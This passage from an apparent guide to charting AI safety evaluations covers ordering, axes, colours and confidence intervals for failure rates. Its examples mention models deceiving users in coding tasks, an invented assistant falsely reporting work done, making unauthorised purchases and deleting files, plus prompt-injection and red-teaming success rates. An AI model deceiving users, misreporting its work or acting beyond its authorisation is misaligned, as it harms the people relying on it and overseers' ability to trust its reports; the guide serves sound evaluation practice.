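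Dates need more care than other labels, because readers expect time to run in one direction. *The Arrangement of Marks Impacts Afforded Messages* reproduces a chart of COVID-19 cases in five US counties that sorted the bars by height regardless of date. Cases seemed to fall steadily, when they had actually risen first. A chart of successive models sorted by failure rate could create the same false trend if readers assume the newest model is on the right.

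Readers can mistake the order of categories in a taxonomy for a ranking. The safety benchmark AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, groups twelve hazards as physical, non-physical and contextual. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists them alphabetically within each group, so child sexual exploitation comes first. A reader could easily assume that it comes first because it is the gravest, and then wrongly conclude that sex-related crimes are graver than violent crimes, which come two places later.

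Of the five rules, only a severity rule supports a conclusion about harm. The evaluator should set it before seeing the results. Otherwise, she could choose an order that moves an embarrassing category down the page.

### Evaluators that avoid ranking

Health agencies have long faced this choice because they publish comparisons of hospitals and insurers. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes in *Ordering Health Care Organizations in a Quality Report* that almost all early reports were alphabetical. Alphabetical order makes a given provider easy to find and stays the same from one measure to the next, and providers tend to regard it as "neutral". But it makes high and low performers much harder for consumers to pick out.

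Alphabetical order favours names early in the alphabet, whatever their results. Renaming a category can also move it, even if the test has not changed. For example, OpenAI renamed its "violence" test "gore", which would have moved its bar in an alphabetical chart from near the end to before "harassment".

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that tests security products against imitations of real attackers, does not rank them. In announcing its latest round, it listed the eleven participants from Acronis to WithSecure and said that the evaluations "do not rank vendors" because they are meant to help organisations find a product that fits their own needs. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* had earlier explained that the tests are not a competitive analysis, since the evaluators work with each vendor independently.

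Other people still ranked the products. The research firm Forrester reports that within minutes of one release, a vendor emailed to say that it had "dominated" the evaluation. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, Forrester adds that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE has not said which outcomes indicate better performance. Leaving out a ranking is honest when the data do not support one, but readers still need to know which comparisons they can make, or vendors will supply their own.

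Ordering systems by grade, and alphabetically within each grade, is a compromise between a full ranking and an alphabetical list. MLCommons orders its table of 15 systems this way, from "Very Good" to "Poor". It could have printed a full ranking, because the grades derive from a calculated score (*AILuminate*, 2025). MLCommons does not give a reason for the order on its results page, but it warns there of "substantial uncertainty" from the choice of prompts, errors by the judging models and variation in a system's responses. It also says in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that the comparisons show only "approximate standings".

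The order within a band needs a label. Claude 3.5 Haiku comes first in the MLCommons table because its name begins with C, but readers who do not notice that the order is alphabetical could think it was the safest system tested. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory that tests antivirus software, prevents this by writing "in alphabetical order" before its list of vendors that won awards in 2025.

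Designers can also divide a list into groups of comparable systems and rank only within each group. TPC, an industry body that runs benchmarks for database systems, groups its results by database size because it considers comparisons across sizes misleading. For its French-language results, MLCommons lists bare models separately from systems that may include filters and other safeguards. It also separately lists three systems whose developers had prohibited testing or asked it to omit the results. Readers can then see that these systems are missing and are less likely to interpret their absence as a pass or a fail.

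### Orders set by tools

Often nobody chooses the order deliberately. The widely used charting package ggplot sorts bars alphabetically unless the user specifies otherwise (R for the Rest of Us, *How to Order Bars and Lines in ggplot*, 2023). Red-teaming tools can default to an order that amounts to a ranking.

Strands Agents, a software library for building and testing AI agents, prints every attack in a table headed "worst first", according to *Reading the report*, a page of its documentation. The table is sorted by a judge's score between 0 and 1, so the "worst" attack is the one the judge scored as most successful. The table does not show the severity of each attack's goal, which the library stores in a separate field, from "low" to "critical". An attack with a low-severity goal and a score of 0.95 would therefore appear above one with a critical goal and a score of 0.82.

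A worst-first table can also make an attack that failed to run look like one the agent resisted. In the documentation's example, an attack with the result "ERROR" and a score of 0.00 appears at the bottom of the table, where readers would look for the agent's strongest defences. The library rightly leaves this attack out of the attack success rate.

The order suits a developer who wants to read the transcripts of the most likely breaches first, but it is misleading in a public report. Evaluators set the severity field as part of the attack goal, so they can sort by severity first and by score within each level. They can list the failed runs separately.

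### Experiments on position and grouping

Quadri and Rosen found in their survey that sorting had received little attention as a task in its own right. The most direct test of its effects is in *The Arrangement of Marks Impacts Afforded Messages*, by Fygenson, Franconeri and Bertini. In their experiment on order, 147 people in the United States saw four versions of a bar chart of six companies' sales. The bars were in alphabetical, descending or ascending order, or had the tallest in the middle. For each of several statements, such as "Company M sold the second largest number of items", participants chose the version that made the statement most obvious.

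Descending order worked best for statements about the second- and third-largest values, and had a weaker advantage for statements about the largest. Ascending order worked best for statements about the three smallest values. Alphabetical order worked best for a statement comparing the first three companies alphabetically with the last three, presumably because it placed the companies in each group next to each other.

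This is good evidence that order changes which facts stand out. But participants judged true statements that the researchers had written, so the experiment cannot show whether sorting a chart leads people to false conclusions, for example that the most frequent failure is the most harmful.

In a test with 140 people, the same researchers found that gaps dividing the bars into groups made statements about those groups more obvious and the highest and lowest bars overall less obvious. Putting gaps between results from tests that are not comparable should therefore weaken the impression of a single ranking, although the experiment did not measure how much of that impression remains.

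In *Visual Arrangements of Bar Charts Influence Comparisons in Viewer Takeaways* (Xiong, Setlur and colleagues, 2021), 74 participants each saw eight charts and wrote two takeaways of their own for each chart. The researchers extracted 1,100 comparisons from these takeaways. The charts showed two groups of three values, such as sales of two ice cream flavours in three markets. A safety chart of two assistants and three failure types has the same structure.

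The researchers compared four layouts. Two of them matter most here: one gave each group its own set of bars, side by side, and the other paired the bars so that both flavours stood together for each market. In safety terms, their results were as follows:

- Comparing the two assistants on one failure type was the most common comparison, at 28%, and its frequency did not depend significantly on the layout.
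- Separate sets of bars led more people to compare one failure type with the others within a single assistant.
- Paired bars made that comparison less common, but led more people to combine both assistants' bars and compare the failure types overall.

Pairing the bars is therefore not enough to stop readers from comparing failure types whose tests differed in difficulty. Designers also can't rely on intuition to choose a layout. Xiong and colleagues asked visualisation experts which layout they would use to encourage each of five comparisons, and the experts' preferences matched the participants' behaviour for only two of the five.

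Research on healthcare lists gives conflicting results. Damman, Hendriks and colleagues (2011) tested several ways of presenting the quality of care providers in *Consumers’ interpretation and use of comparative information*. According to *Patients’ Need for Tailored Comparative Health Care Information*, they found that people chose the best provider more often from an alphabetical list than from one ordered by performance. Other studies found that performance order helped. *The effect of public reporting presentation on patients’ decision making*, which describes an experiment in Yunnan, China, suggests that Americans are more used to rankings and Dutch people to alphabetical lists. That is only a guess, but it is a reason to test a chart on its actual audience. The participants in Yunnan had more trouble when the results were in no order.

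In these studies, choosing the best provider counted as using the information well, which makes sense only if one provider really is better. They provide little evidence on whether an ordered list leads readers to believe in a difference that does not exist.

### Whether refusal categories are ordered

Refusal, partial answer and compliance seem to have a natural order, and ONS advises designers to keep a natural order even when sorting by value would give a different one. But which end counts as failure depends on the request. Do-Not-Answer (2023) contains requests that a responsible model should not follow, while XSTest (2023) mainly checks whether models refuse safe requests that sound dangerous.

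How much of the requested content a response delivers is a more stable basis for the order, and it works for both harmful and harmless requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified responses this way in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, ignoring whether the model had announced a refusal. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partially in 4%, and replied without complying in 77%.

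Li and colleagues then classified the reasons that models gave for not complying. Models gave ethical reasons in 70% of cases, no reason in 23%, their own rules in 6% and lack of ability in 1%. These categories have no natural order, so sorting them by percentage is reasonable. The researchers also recorded features such as apologies and offers of other help. These can occur together, so their percentages do not add up to 100%.

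Studies define even the middle category differently. Li and colleagues count an answer as partial if it delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines partial compliance as general information that the user cannot act on, given without an explicit refusal. It places this on a "spectrum" between redirection and full compliance, but counts it as a form of refusal in its user study. Li and colleagues would probably classify much of it as non-compliance with an alternative, a feature they found in 39% of refusals. A bar labelled "partial" would therefore show different things under the two schemes.

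Some responses have no place in the order at all:

| Response | Requested content delivered | If the request is harmful | If the request is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance | None | Desired outcome | Failure |
| Partial answer | Some | Depends on which part | Depends on which part |
| Full compliance | All | Failure | Desired outcome |
| Clarifying question | None yet | Undecided | Undecided, and often appropriate if the request is unclear |
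| Incoherent answer | Nothing usable | No harm, but no evidence of caution | Failure, but not from excessive caution |
| Block by an external filter | None | The filter worked, and the model remains untested | The filter failed, and the model remains untested |

If a user asks how many sleeping pills would be dangerous and the assistant asks why they want to know, the reply is non-compliance under Li and colleagues' definition, because the assistant has not delivered what the user asked for. But the assistant might give a full answer in its next message. Counting incoherent answers as refusals is worse, because it would make a broken model look very cautious.

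Li and colleagues did not classify filter blocks, which made up 2% of cases. A further 0.5% of responses had no label because the judge model refused to classify them. A chart can show such cases after the three ordered categories, separated by a gap, much as ONS puts "other" and "did not answer" last. Separate panels for harmful and harmless requests should both run from none of the content delivered to all of the content delivered, with a label in each panel at the end that counts as failure.

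## Choosing marks, axes and colours

After ordering the categories, the designer has to choose a chart type. Every chart type adds something to the table of numbers, such as a total, an area or a colour boundary. The chart is sound if that addition corresponds to something in the data.

| Chart type | What it shows | What it adds | When it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | One number per category, as a length | A filled amount between zero and the value | For counts and rates, with an axis that starts at zero |
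| Dot plot | One number per category, as a position | Very little | For counts, rates and averages, including values in a narrow range |
| Stacked bar | How a total divides into categories | A whole that the segments add up to | When each case has exactly one category and all share one denominator |
| Pie chart | The same, for one total at a time | The same whole, without an axis | Under the same conditions, with few categories |
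| Treemap | Shares of a total, as rectangles nested in groups | A whole and a hierarchy | Under the same conditions, with many categories and no need for precision |
| Radar chart | One system's values on axes around a circle | An area that depends on the order of the axes | Rarely, because a dot plot shows the same values without the area |
| Heat map | A grid of values, as shades | Visible boundaries where the colour changes | When every cell measures the same thing on the same scale |

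### Bars and dots

People read ordinary bars and dots about equally well. The Psychonomic Society's *You can obscure a lot by just plotting* describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which participants picked the larger of two values. They did no better with bars on a common baseline than with dots, but did worse with bars that started at different heights.

A bar fills the space from zero up to the value, which suits a count because you can picture 30 privacy leaks as 30 stacked units. It suits an average less well because the cases behind an average lie on both sides of it. The psychologists Newman and Scholl found that people looking at a bar of an average tend to think values inside the bar are more likely than values equally far above its top. They called this the within-the-bar bias.

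*The Paradox of Certainty* compares several ways of drawing averages and reports that bars led to the least accurate estimates. Many participants read the average from the middle of the bar instead of its top edge, despite clear labels and instructions. Dots worked better, although a lone dot can make a result look more certain than it is.

Many averages in safety reports are hard to recognise as averages. A single-attempt attack success rate, for instance, is the average of the success rates for the individual requests. The two systems described earlier both have a rate of 10%, but one is equally vulnerable to every request and the other always fails on one request in ten. Their bars would be identical, but if the tester had made 50 attempts at each request, a plot with one dot per request would put the first system's dots around 10% and the second's at 0% and 100%.

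### Stacked bars, pies and treemaps

Refusal categories usually suit a stacked bar. Li and colleagues put each response to a harmful request into exactly one of five categories: full compliance, partial compliance, non-compliance, filter block or unlabelled. The segments therefore add up to all the responses.

Failure types often don't meet this condition. The invented office assistant's 52 failed attempts, for example, have 56 labels. Stacking the failure rates would be worse than stacking the labels, because each rate has its own denominator and their sum is not a share of anything. The assistant's five rates of 6%, 10%, 5%, 12% and 0% add up to 33%, about five times its overall failure rate of 6.5%.

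Even when a stacked bar is appropriate, it is harder to read than separate bars because most of its segments have no common baseline. In a bar that always runs to 100%, only the segments at the two ends start from a fixed edge. For harmful requests, the designer can put full compliance at one end and non-compliance at the other, which leaves partial answers in the middle without a fixed edge. If readers need to compare the partial answers, those should have their own row of bars.

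A pie chart also implies that its values make up a whole. The evidence against pies is weaker than charting guides suggest. The guides tend to discourage them on the grounds that people read angles less accurately than positions. *The Risks of Ranking* (Davis, Pu and colleagues, 2022) repeated the best-known experiment behind this advice, by Cleveland and McGill, with enough trials to study each participant separately. The 109 participants saw plain charts of five values, two of them marked, and were asked what percentage the smaller marked value was of the larger. Each person answered 1,200 questions, split evenly between bar charts, stacked bars, pies and bubble charts.

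Ordinary bars gave the smallest errors on average. The other three charts differed from each other by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, less than the typical difference between two people. Between 20% and 25% of people consistently did better with another chart than with bars, and Davis and colleagues expect fewer than 40% of people to share the standard ranking of bars first and pies second.

Ordinary bars are still the safest choice for an unknown audience. Ranking pies and stacked bars by average accuracy does little to predict how well a given reader will read them, so practical reasons matter more when choosing between the two. Stacked bars for several assistants, unlike pies, can sit under one another on a single axis. Neither chart is acceptable for overlapping labels, however accurately people read it.

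Treemaps can show more categories. If a benchmark has twelve harm categories in three groups, the designer can draw three large rectangles and divide each into smaller ones whose areas show the number of failures. But *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* cites research finding that people consistently underestimate areas. A category with no failures, such as the office assistant's file deletions, also has no rectangle.

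### The area of a radar chart

In a radar chart, each category has an axis extending from a common centre. The designer marks the system's value on each axis and joins neighbouring marks to make a closed shape, often filled with colour. The shape's area is conspicuous, but it changes with the order of the axes and does not measure anything.

Suppose there are k axes at equal angles, with values v₁ to vₖ. Each pair of neighbouring values forms two sides of a triangle with its tip at the centre. The angle at the tip is 2π/k, so the triangle's area is half the product of the two values times the sine of that angle. Adding up the triangles gives

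area = ½ × sin(2π/k) × (v₁v₂ + v₂v₃ + … + vₖv₁).

Only products of neighbours appear in the sum, so high values contribute most when they are next to each other. Take an assistant that fails in 90% of attempts for three failure types and in 10% for three others. With six axes, ½ × sin(2π/6) is 0.433. Apart from rotations and mirror images, there are three ways to arrange the values:

| Values in order around the circle | Sum of products | Area |
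|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.51 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

The same results can thus fill more than three times as much area in one axis order as in another. A second assistant that failed in 50% of attempts for each of the six types would also have an average failure rate of 50%, but its area would be 0.65 in any order. It would look safer than the first assistant if the designer grouped the first assistant's high values together, and more dangerous if the designer alternated them with the low ones.

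Area would mislead readers even with a fixed order. If a new version halves every failure rate, its shape shrinks to a quarter of the old area. If the second assistant's rate drops to zero for one of the six types, its average falls by a sixth but its area falls by a third, because that value was a side of two of the six triangles that make up the shape.

This argument is geometrical and does not show how much readers rely on the area. Zeng and Battle's review of perception studies does not address this because it excluded radar charts and treemaps. But a dot plot of the same six values has no area to misread and takes up less space. A designer who has to keep a radar chart should leave the shape unfilled, print the values, and use the same order of axes for every system and every edition of the report.

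### Axes that do not start at zero

Bars, too, can show the wrong proportions if the axis does not start at zero. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart of a tax rate that was due to rise by 4.6 percentage points. The second bar is six times as tall as the first, although the second rate is only 1.13 times the first.

*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when a bar chart's axis was cut off. The effect persisted after the researchers taught people about it, and people who scored well on a test of graph literacy were no less affected. PhD students were also susceptible, though those in quantitative fields were slightly less so when they had not been warned.

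Correll and colleagues tested the common belief that cutting the axis matters only for bar charts, because line charts encode values by position. In their first experiment, 40 people each rated 48 charts on a five-point scale for how different the values were, or how quickly they were changing. The axis started at 0%, 25% or 50%. Starting it at 25% instead of 0% raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and the researchers found no significant difference between bars and lines.

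A visible break in the axis, which some believe puts readers on guard, clearly did not remove the problem in the second experiment. The 32 participants saw ordinary cut-off bars, bars with a gap near the bottom, and bars that faded out below the axis. Neither the gap nor the fade reduced their ratings significantly, but the comparison was borderline and the group was small, so a modest benefit is still possible.

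The effect persisted even when participants had to read the axis. In the third experiment, 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before giving their rating. They estimated the difference between the bars about as well wherever the axis started, but still rated it as more severe when more of the axis was missing. A reader can evidently know that two refusal rates are 92% and 96% and still think the gap is huge.

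The strongest evidence for cutting the axis concerns accuracy. In *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, Long and Kay (2024) asked people to read grouped bar charts of monthly profits in two years. Cutting the axis made little or no difference to how well they compared or estimated the gap between two bars. It was also mostly harmless when they judged percentage changes, unless the cut reversed which change looked larger.

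Such a reversal can easily happen with failure rates. Suppose that between two versions of an assistant, privacy leaks rise from 12% to 18% of attempts and false reports from 10% to 14%. On an axis that starts at zero, the bar for leaks grows by 50% and the bar for false reports by 40%. If the axis starts at 8%, the visible bar for leaks goes from 4 to 10 units, or 2.5 times as long, and the bar for false reports goes from 2 to 6, or 3 times as long. False reports now appear to have the larger relative increase. With these numbers, the reversal happens whenever the axis starts above 6%.

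The two sets of findings are compatible because one concerns how accurately people read values and the other concerns how large a difference seems to them. In a safety report, a misleading impression of the difference is usually a greater danger than a misread value, because readers are more likely to remember that one system was "far safer" than that it was four points ahead.

Correll and colleagues nevertheless reject a rule that every axis must start at zero. One of their examples is a chart of global temperature whose axis starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which flattens decades of warming into a nearly level line. They argue that the designer must decide how large a difference ought to look. For safety results, a reasonable practice is to always start bars at zero and to use dots on a cut-off axis when a small difference matters. Unlike bars, dots do not represent values by their length.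 They may still exaggerate the difference, as lines did, so the subtitle should state the range of the axis.

### Success rates and failure rates

Many safety results have only two outcomes, and the designer can plot either the successes or the failures. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of cases in which the model resisted the attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. The share of cases in which it gave in therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The table shows how long the bars would be, in percentage points, under four designs:

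| What the designer plots | Earlier result | GPT-6 Astra | Longer bar divided by shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, axis from 0% | 96.23 | 99.79 | 1.04 |
| Success, axis from 90% | 6.23 | 9.79 | 1.6 |
| Success, axis from 96% | 0.23 | 3.79 | 16 |
| Failure, axis from 0% | 3.77 | 0.21 | 18 |

The two designs with a zero baseline both accurately show a difference of 3.56 percentage points, but the bars look almost equal in one design, while one bar nearly disappears in the other. The two middle designs are not accurate in this way, because the ratios between their bars depend on where the designer chose to cut the axis.

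For rare and harmful events, it is usually better to chart the failure rate than the success rate. Failure rates of 3.77% and 0.21% would mean that 377 and 21 of every 10,000 attacks get through. People who have to deal with the consequences care about those counts, which are hard to see in a chart of success rates.

But a ratio of two small rates can change a lot when either rate changes slightly. If Astra's failure rate were 0.31% instead of 0.21%, the fall would be 12-fold rather than 18-fold, although the bar would barely change. The ratio also describes only the attacks in that test, so it would not support the claim "18 times safer". Printing both rates and the number of cases beside the bars shows readers both the fall and the small numbers behind it.

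When the rates in a chart range from 0.2% to 30%, a logarithmic axis keeps the small ones legible because equal distances on it represent equal ratios. It works for dots but not for bars, because the axis has no zero for a bar to start from. A result of zero failures can't be plotted on it either, so the designer has to show that result separately.

Mixing the two framings can also mislead readers. In the Astra card, Gray Swan's chart of successful attacks, where lower is better, comes directly after the chart of successful defences, where higher is better. A reader who skims could mistake Astra's 8.5% in the attack chart for a terrible score. The designer should use one direction throughout a page, or label every axis "higher is safer" or "lower is safer".

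Results that fall outside one category do not always belong to its opposite. Li and colleagues found full compliance with 17% of harmful requests, but the other 83% includes partial answers, filter blocks and responses that the judge refused to classify. An accurate label for the 83% would be "no full compliance" rather than "safe".

### Labels that contradict the bars

In August 2025, OpenAI showed several charts with obvious drawing errors during its launch presentation for GPT-5. One compared how often GPT-5 and an older model, o3, deceived users in coding tasks. The data graphics website FlowingData pointed out that the bar labelled 50.0% was shorter than the one labelled 47.4%. In a chart of scores on a coding benchmark, the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both.

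In OpenAI's deception chart, the bars were right but GPT-5's label was wrong. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that the o3 bar was about three times as tall as the GPT-5 bar. OpenAI later published a chart that put GPT-5's deception rate at 16.5%, and o3's 47.4% is 2.9 times that. In the coding chart, the labels were right and OpenAI corrected the bars.

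PC Gamer took the revised deception rate as a sign of a simple mistake. That is the most plausible explanation, because the wrong label made GPT-5 look worse than o3, which no developer would want at a launch. But the error in the coding chart flattered GPT-5, because the bar for its score of 74.9% was far taller than the bar for o3's 69.1%.

Dividing each bar's length by its printed value is a quick test that would have caught both errors, because the result should be the same for every bar in a chart. In the deception chart, if the GPT-5 bar is 1 cm tall and the o3 bar is 2.9 cm, the results are 0.02 and 0.06. The safest way to avoid such errors is to have the charting program produce both the bars and the labels from one table, with no labels typed by hand.

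The test detects a mismatch between a bar and its label but not the cause. A reader who saw only the presentation could not have known which to believe, and the two implied opposite conclusions about which model deceived users more often. The test also misses unclear denominators when the bars are drawn correctly. OpenAI's revised coding chart came with a note that the scores covered 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which led some observers to ask what had been left out.

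### Heat maps and their boundaries

A bar chart of ten systems and twelve harm areas would need 120 bars. A heat map shows the same results as a grid of cells shaded by value, so a row or column that stands out is easy to spot. It suits a test in which every system faced the same cases. If each harm area has its own set of requests, white space between the areas can discourage readers from comparing shades across them.

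Many charting tools stretch a heat map's colour scale from the lowest value in the data to the highest. If all the failure rates lie between 2% and 4%, the 4% cells get the darkest shade and look alarming. A cut-off axis exaggerates small differences in the same way. The designer can prevent this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance and using the same scale for every heat map in the report. Untested cells need a pattern or the words "not tested", because a blank cell looks like a failure rate of zero.

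Researchers have disagreed about colour scales for decades. They have generally recommended a single hue that runs evenly from pale to dark and warned against rainbow scales, but *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* cites experiments that complicate this advice. Participants saw four colour-coded maps and had to find the one that differed from the others. In one study, they did best with a rainbow scale and worst with an even scale of blues. In a follow-up, the rainbow worked better when the odd map differed in its overall distribution, while the single hue worked better when the difference was confined to one small region.

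A rainbow scale may help people recognise large patterns by dividing a smooth surface into bands of red, green and blue. That benefit probably does not carry over to a grid of failure rates, because its rows and columns do not form a surface. A sudden change from green to yellow in the grid would look like a threshold that nobody had set, so a single hue is still the better default.

The paper argues more broadly, from cases like this one, that experiments on encodings cannot predict how well people will read a particular chart, because people see an image, which also depends on the data and on small details of the design. It cites vision research showing that people are slow to find an O among many Qs but much faster if the letters are bold. If the argument is right, general rankings of chart types deserve less trust, and a designer has to look at the finished chart with the real numbers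 in it. The argument does not affect faults that follow from arithmetic, such as the changing area of a radar chart or a stacked bar of overlapping labels, because no experiment was needed to establish them.

Designers can also set colour thresholds deliberately. In one of OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces, the models had instructions about when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI printed the rates of unauthorised transactions as plain numbers: 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 4.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 5.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a designer coloured rates below 5% green and those from 5% to 10% yellow, Terra and Luna would get different colours although they are only 0.7 percentage points apart, while Luna and Sol would get the same colour although they are 2.1 points apart. Moving the boundary to 4.5% would leave only Astra in green.

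A boundary between colours is justified if it comes from a rule set before the test, such as one against releasing any model with a rate above 5%. The legend should then state the rule. Without such a rule, continuous shading with the number printed in each cell is more accurate.

### Colours for categories and verdicts

Most bar charts of failure types need only one colour. Each bar's position already identifies its category, so giving each bar its own colour adds no information and could mislead readers. Multiple colours become useful when the same categories recur in several charts or when two systems share a chart.

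If the categories have no order, their colours should differ in hue but be about equally light, because readers easily take darker to mean more. The standard colours of a computer screen differ widely in lightness. On the CIELAB scale of perceived lightness, where black is 0 and white is 100, pure blue is 32, pure red 53, pure green 88 and pure yellow 97. If these four stood for four failure types, a black-and-white printout would show them as an ordered scale with blue as the most severe. Ordered categories should differ in lightness. Refusal, partial answer and full compliance can be three shades of one hue, even though the steps between them are unmeasured.

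A green bar suggests that a result is acceptable and a red bar that it is not, but a 5% failure rate cannot be judged either way until someone has decided what rate is tolerable. A 5% rate might be acceptable for clumsy refusals but not for unauthorised purchases. Colouring refusals is also difficult because whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on the request. If refusals are green in the panels for both harmful and harmless requests, the chart presents refusing harmless requests as a good result. Swapping the colours between panels would correct this but make the same category look like two different ones. Neutral colours for the categories, with a written label for the outcome that counts as failure, avoid both problems.

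Red and green are also hard to tell apart for readers with the most common kinds of colour blindness, who may see a traffic-light scorecard as two sets of similar brownish cells. Blue and orange are a better pair. For example, the web colours #0072B2 (blue) and #D55E00 (orange) have lightness values of 46 and 54, so neither looks much darker than the other, and most colour-blind readers can distinguish them.

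Colours of equal lightness imply no order, but they look the same in a black-and-white printout and to a reader who cannot distinguish the hues. The designer can avoid relying on colour by writing names next to bars or lines instead of using a legend, and by giving each system's dots a different shape. A simple check is to print the chart in greyscale. The colours are acceptable if a reader can still tell which mark belongs to which category, and no category looks worse than another merely because it is darker.

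## Showing uncertainty and deciding whether a ranking is supported

A chart with accurate bars and neutral colours can still show results in an order that is due to chance. In the invented test round, the office assistant made unauthorised purchases in 6 of 50 attempts (12%) and false reports in 12 of 120 (10%). Anyone who ranks purchases above false reports needs to know whether a second round would give the same order.

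Published results often give readers no way to tell whether a ranking is supported. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) observes that researchers typically report performance figures as single numbers with no measure of uncertainty. The paper considers this tolerable for informal comparisons, but not for deciding whether a model meets a required standard.

Official guidance only partly fills the gap. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, invited comments on draft guidance in early 2026. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results but covers only automated benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, excludes both red teaming and the interpretation of results.

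### Intervals for failure rates

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For an observed rate p̂ in n attempts, the textbook version is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For purchases, this gives an interval of 3.0% to 21.0%. For file deletion, with 0 failures in 30 attempts, the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. That would mean the assistant never wrongly deletes a file, which 30 attempts cannot prove.

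Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the textbook 95% confidence interval contains the true success rate. They generated 80,000 artificial datasets of 3 to 100 questions from known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The true rates in these datasets were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but safety failures are often rare, and the interval is especially unreliable for rare events. If the true failure rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts produce no failures, in which case the interval contains only 0% and misses the true rate.

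They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. It computes each standard error from the possible true rate instead of the observed rate, so it does not collapse at zero. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

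half-width = z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

For purchases, the centre is 14.7% and the half-width is 9.1 percentage points. The table gives both intervals for the whole round.

| Failure type | Failures / attempts | Rate | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 24 / 400 | 6% | 3.7–8.3% | 4.1–8.8% |
| False report of work done | 12 / 120 | 10% | 4.6–15.4% | 5.8–16.7% |
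| Privacy leak | 10 / 200 | 5% | 2.0–8.0% | 2.7–9.0% |
| Unauthorised purchase | 6 / 50 | 12% | 3.0–21.0% | 5.6–23.8% |
| File deletion | 0 / 30 | 0% | 0–0% | 0–11.4% |

All five Wilson intervals contain the range from 5.8% to 8.8%, so a true rate of 7% for every failure type would be compatible with each result.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, so 0 out of 30 is hard to reconcile with a rate above 10%. The Wilson limit is slightly higher, mainly because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% beyond its upper end. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. On the chart, file deletion should have a dot at zero, a line up to the Wilson limit of 11.4% and the label "0 of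 30".

### Overlapping intervals and tests of a difference

Two results can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. Suppose that four assistants, A to D, each face 400 different requests from the same pool and fail on 16, 20, 36 and 60 of them. The Wilson interval for the failure rate is 6.6–12.2% for C and 11.8–18.8% for D. These intervals overlap, but the data are sufficient to distinguish C from D.

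The reason is that both assistants are unlikely to be at the unfavourable ends of their intervals at once. One should therefore compute an interval for the difference itself. A method by Newcombe, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as an improvement on the textbook one, builds it from the two Wilson intervals. If the observed rates are p₁ and p₂, with Wilson limits l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂, then

lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

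upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

The interval for D's failure rate minus C's runs from 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. It excludes zero, so D probably fails more often than C on requests of this kind.

If two assistants face the same requests, comparing them request by request can give a more precise answer, because the difficulty of each request cancels out. Suppose two assistants leak private data in 30 and 33 of the same 200 attempts. Treating the results as unrelated gives a difference of 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from about −5.6 to 8.6. If both assistants failed on 28 requests, only the first failed on 2, and only the second failed on 5, the paired interval runs from about −1.1 to 4.1. Both intervals include zero, but only the paired interval rules out a large gap.

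The five failure types in the invented round can be tested first with a chi-squared test of whether they could all share one rate. The overall rate is 6.5%, so the expected counts are 26 failures for harmful instructions, 13 for leaks, 7.8 for false reports, 3.25 for purchases and 1.95 for deletions. The test squares each gap between the observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results for failures and non-failures. The total is 7.9 on 4 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. If all five true rates were equal, about one round in ten would produce differences at least this large. The p-value is only approximate because two of the expected counts are below 5, the usual minimum.

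Fisher's exact test avoids that approximation when comparing two types. Purchases and deletions together had 6 failures in 80 attempts. If the failures were scattered at random over those attempts, all six would fall among the 50 purchase attempts 5.3% of the time. Adding the arrangements at least as unlikely in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.08. This is the smallest p-value for any of the ten pairs, so no pair differs significantly at the 5% level. Comparing purchases with leaks, which had failure rates of 12% and 5%, gives a p-value of about 0.10.

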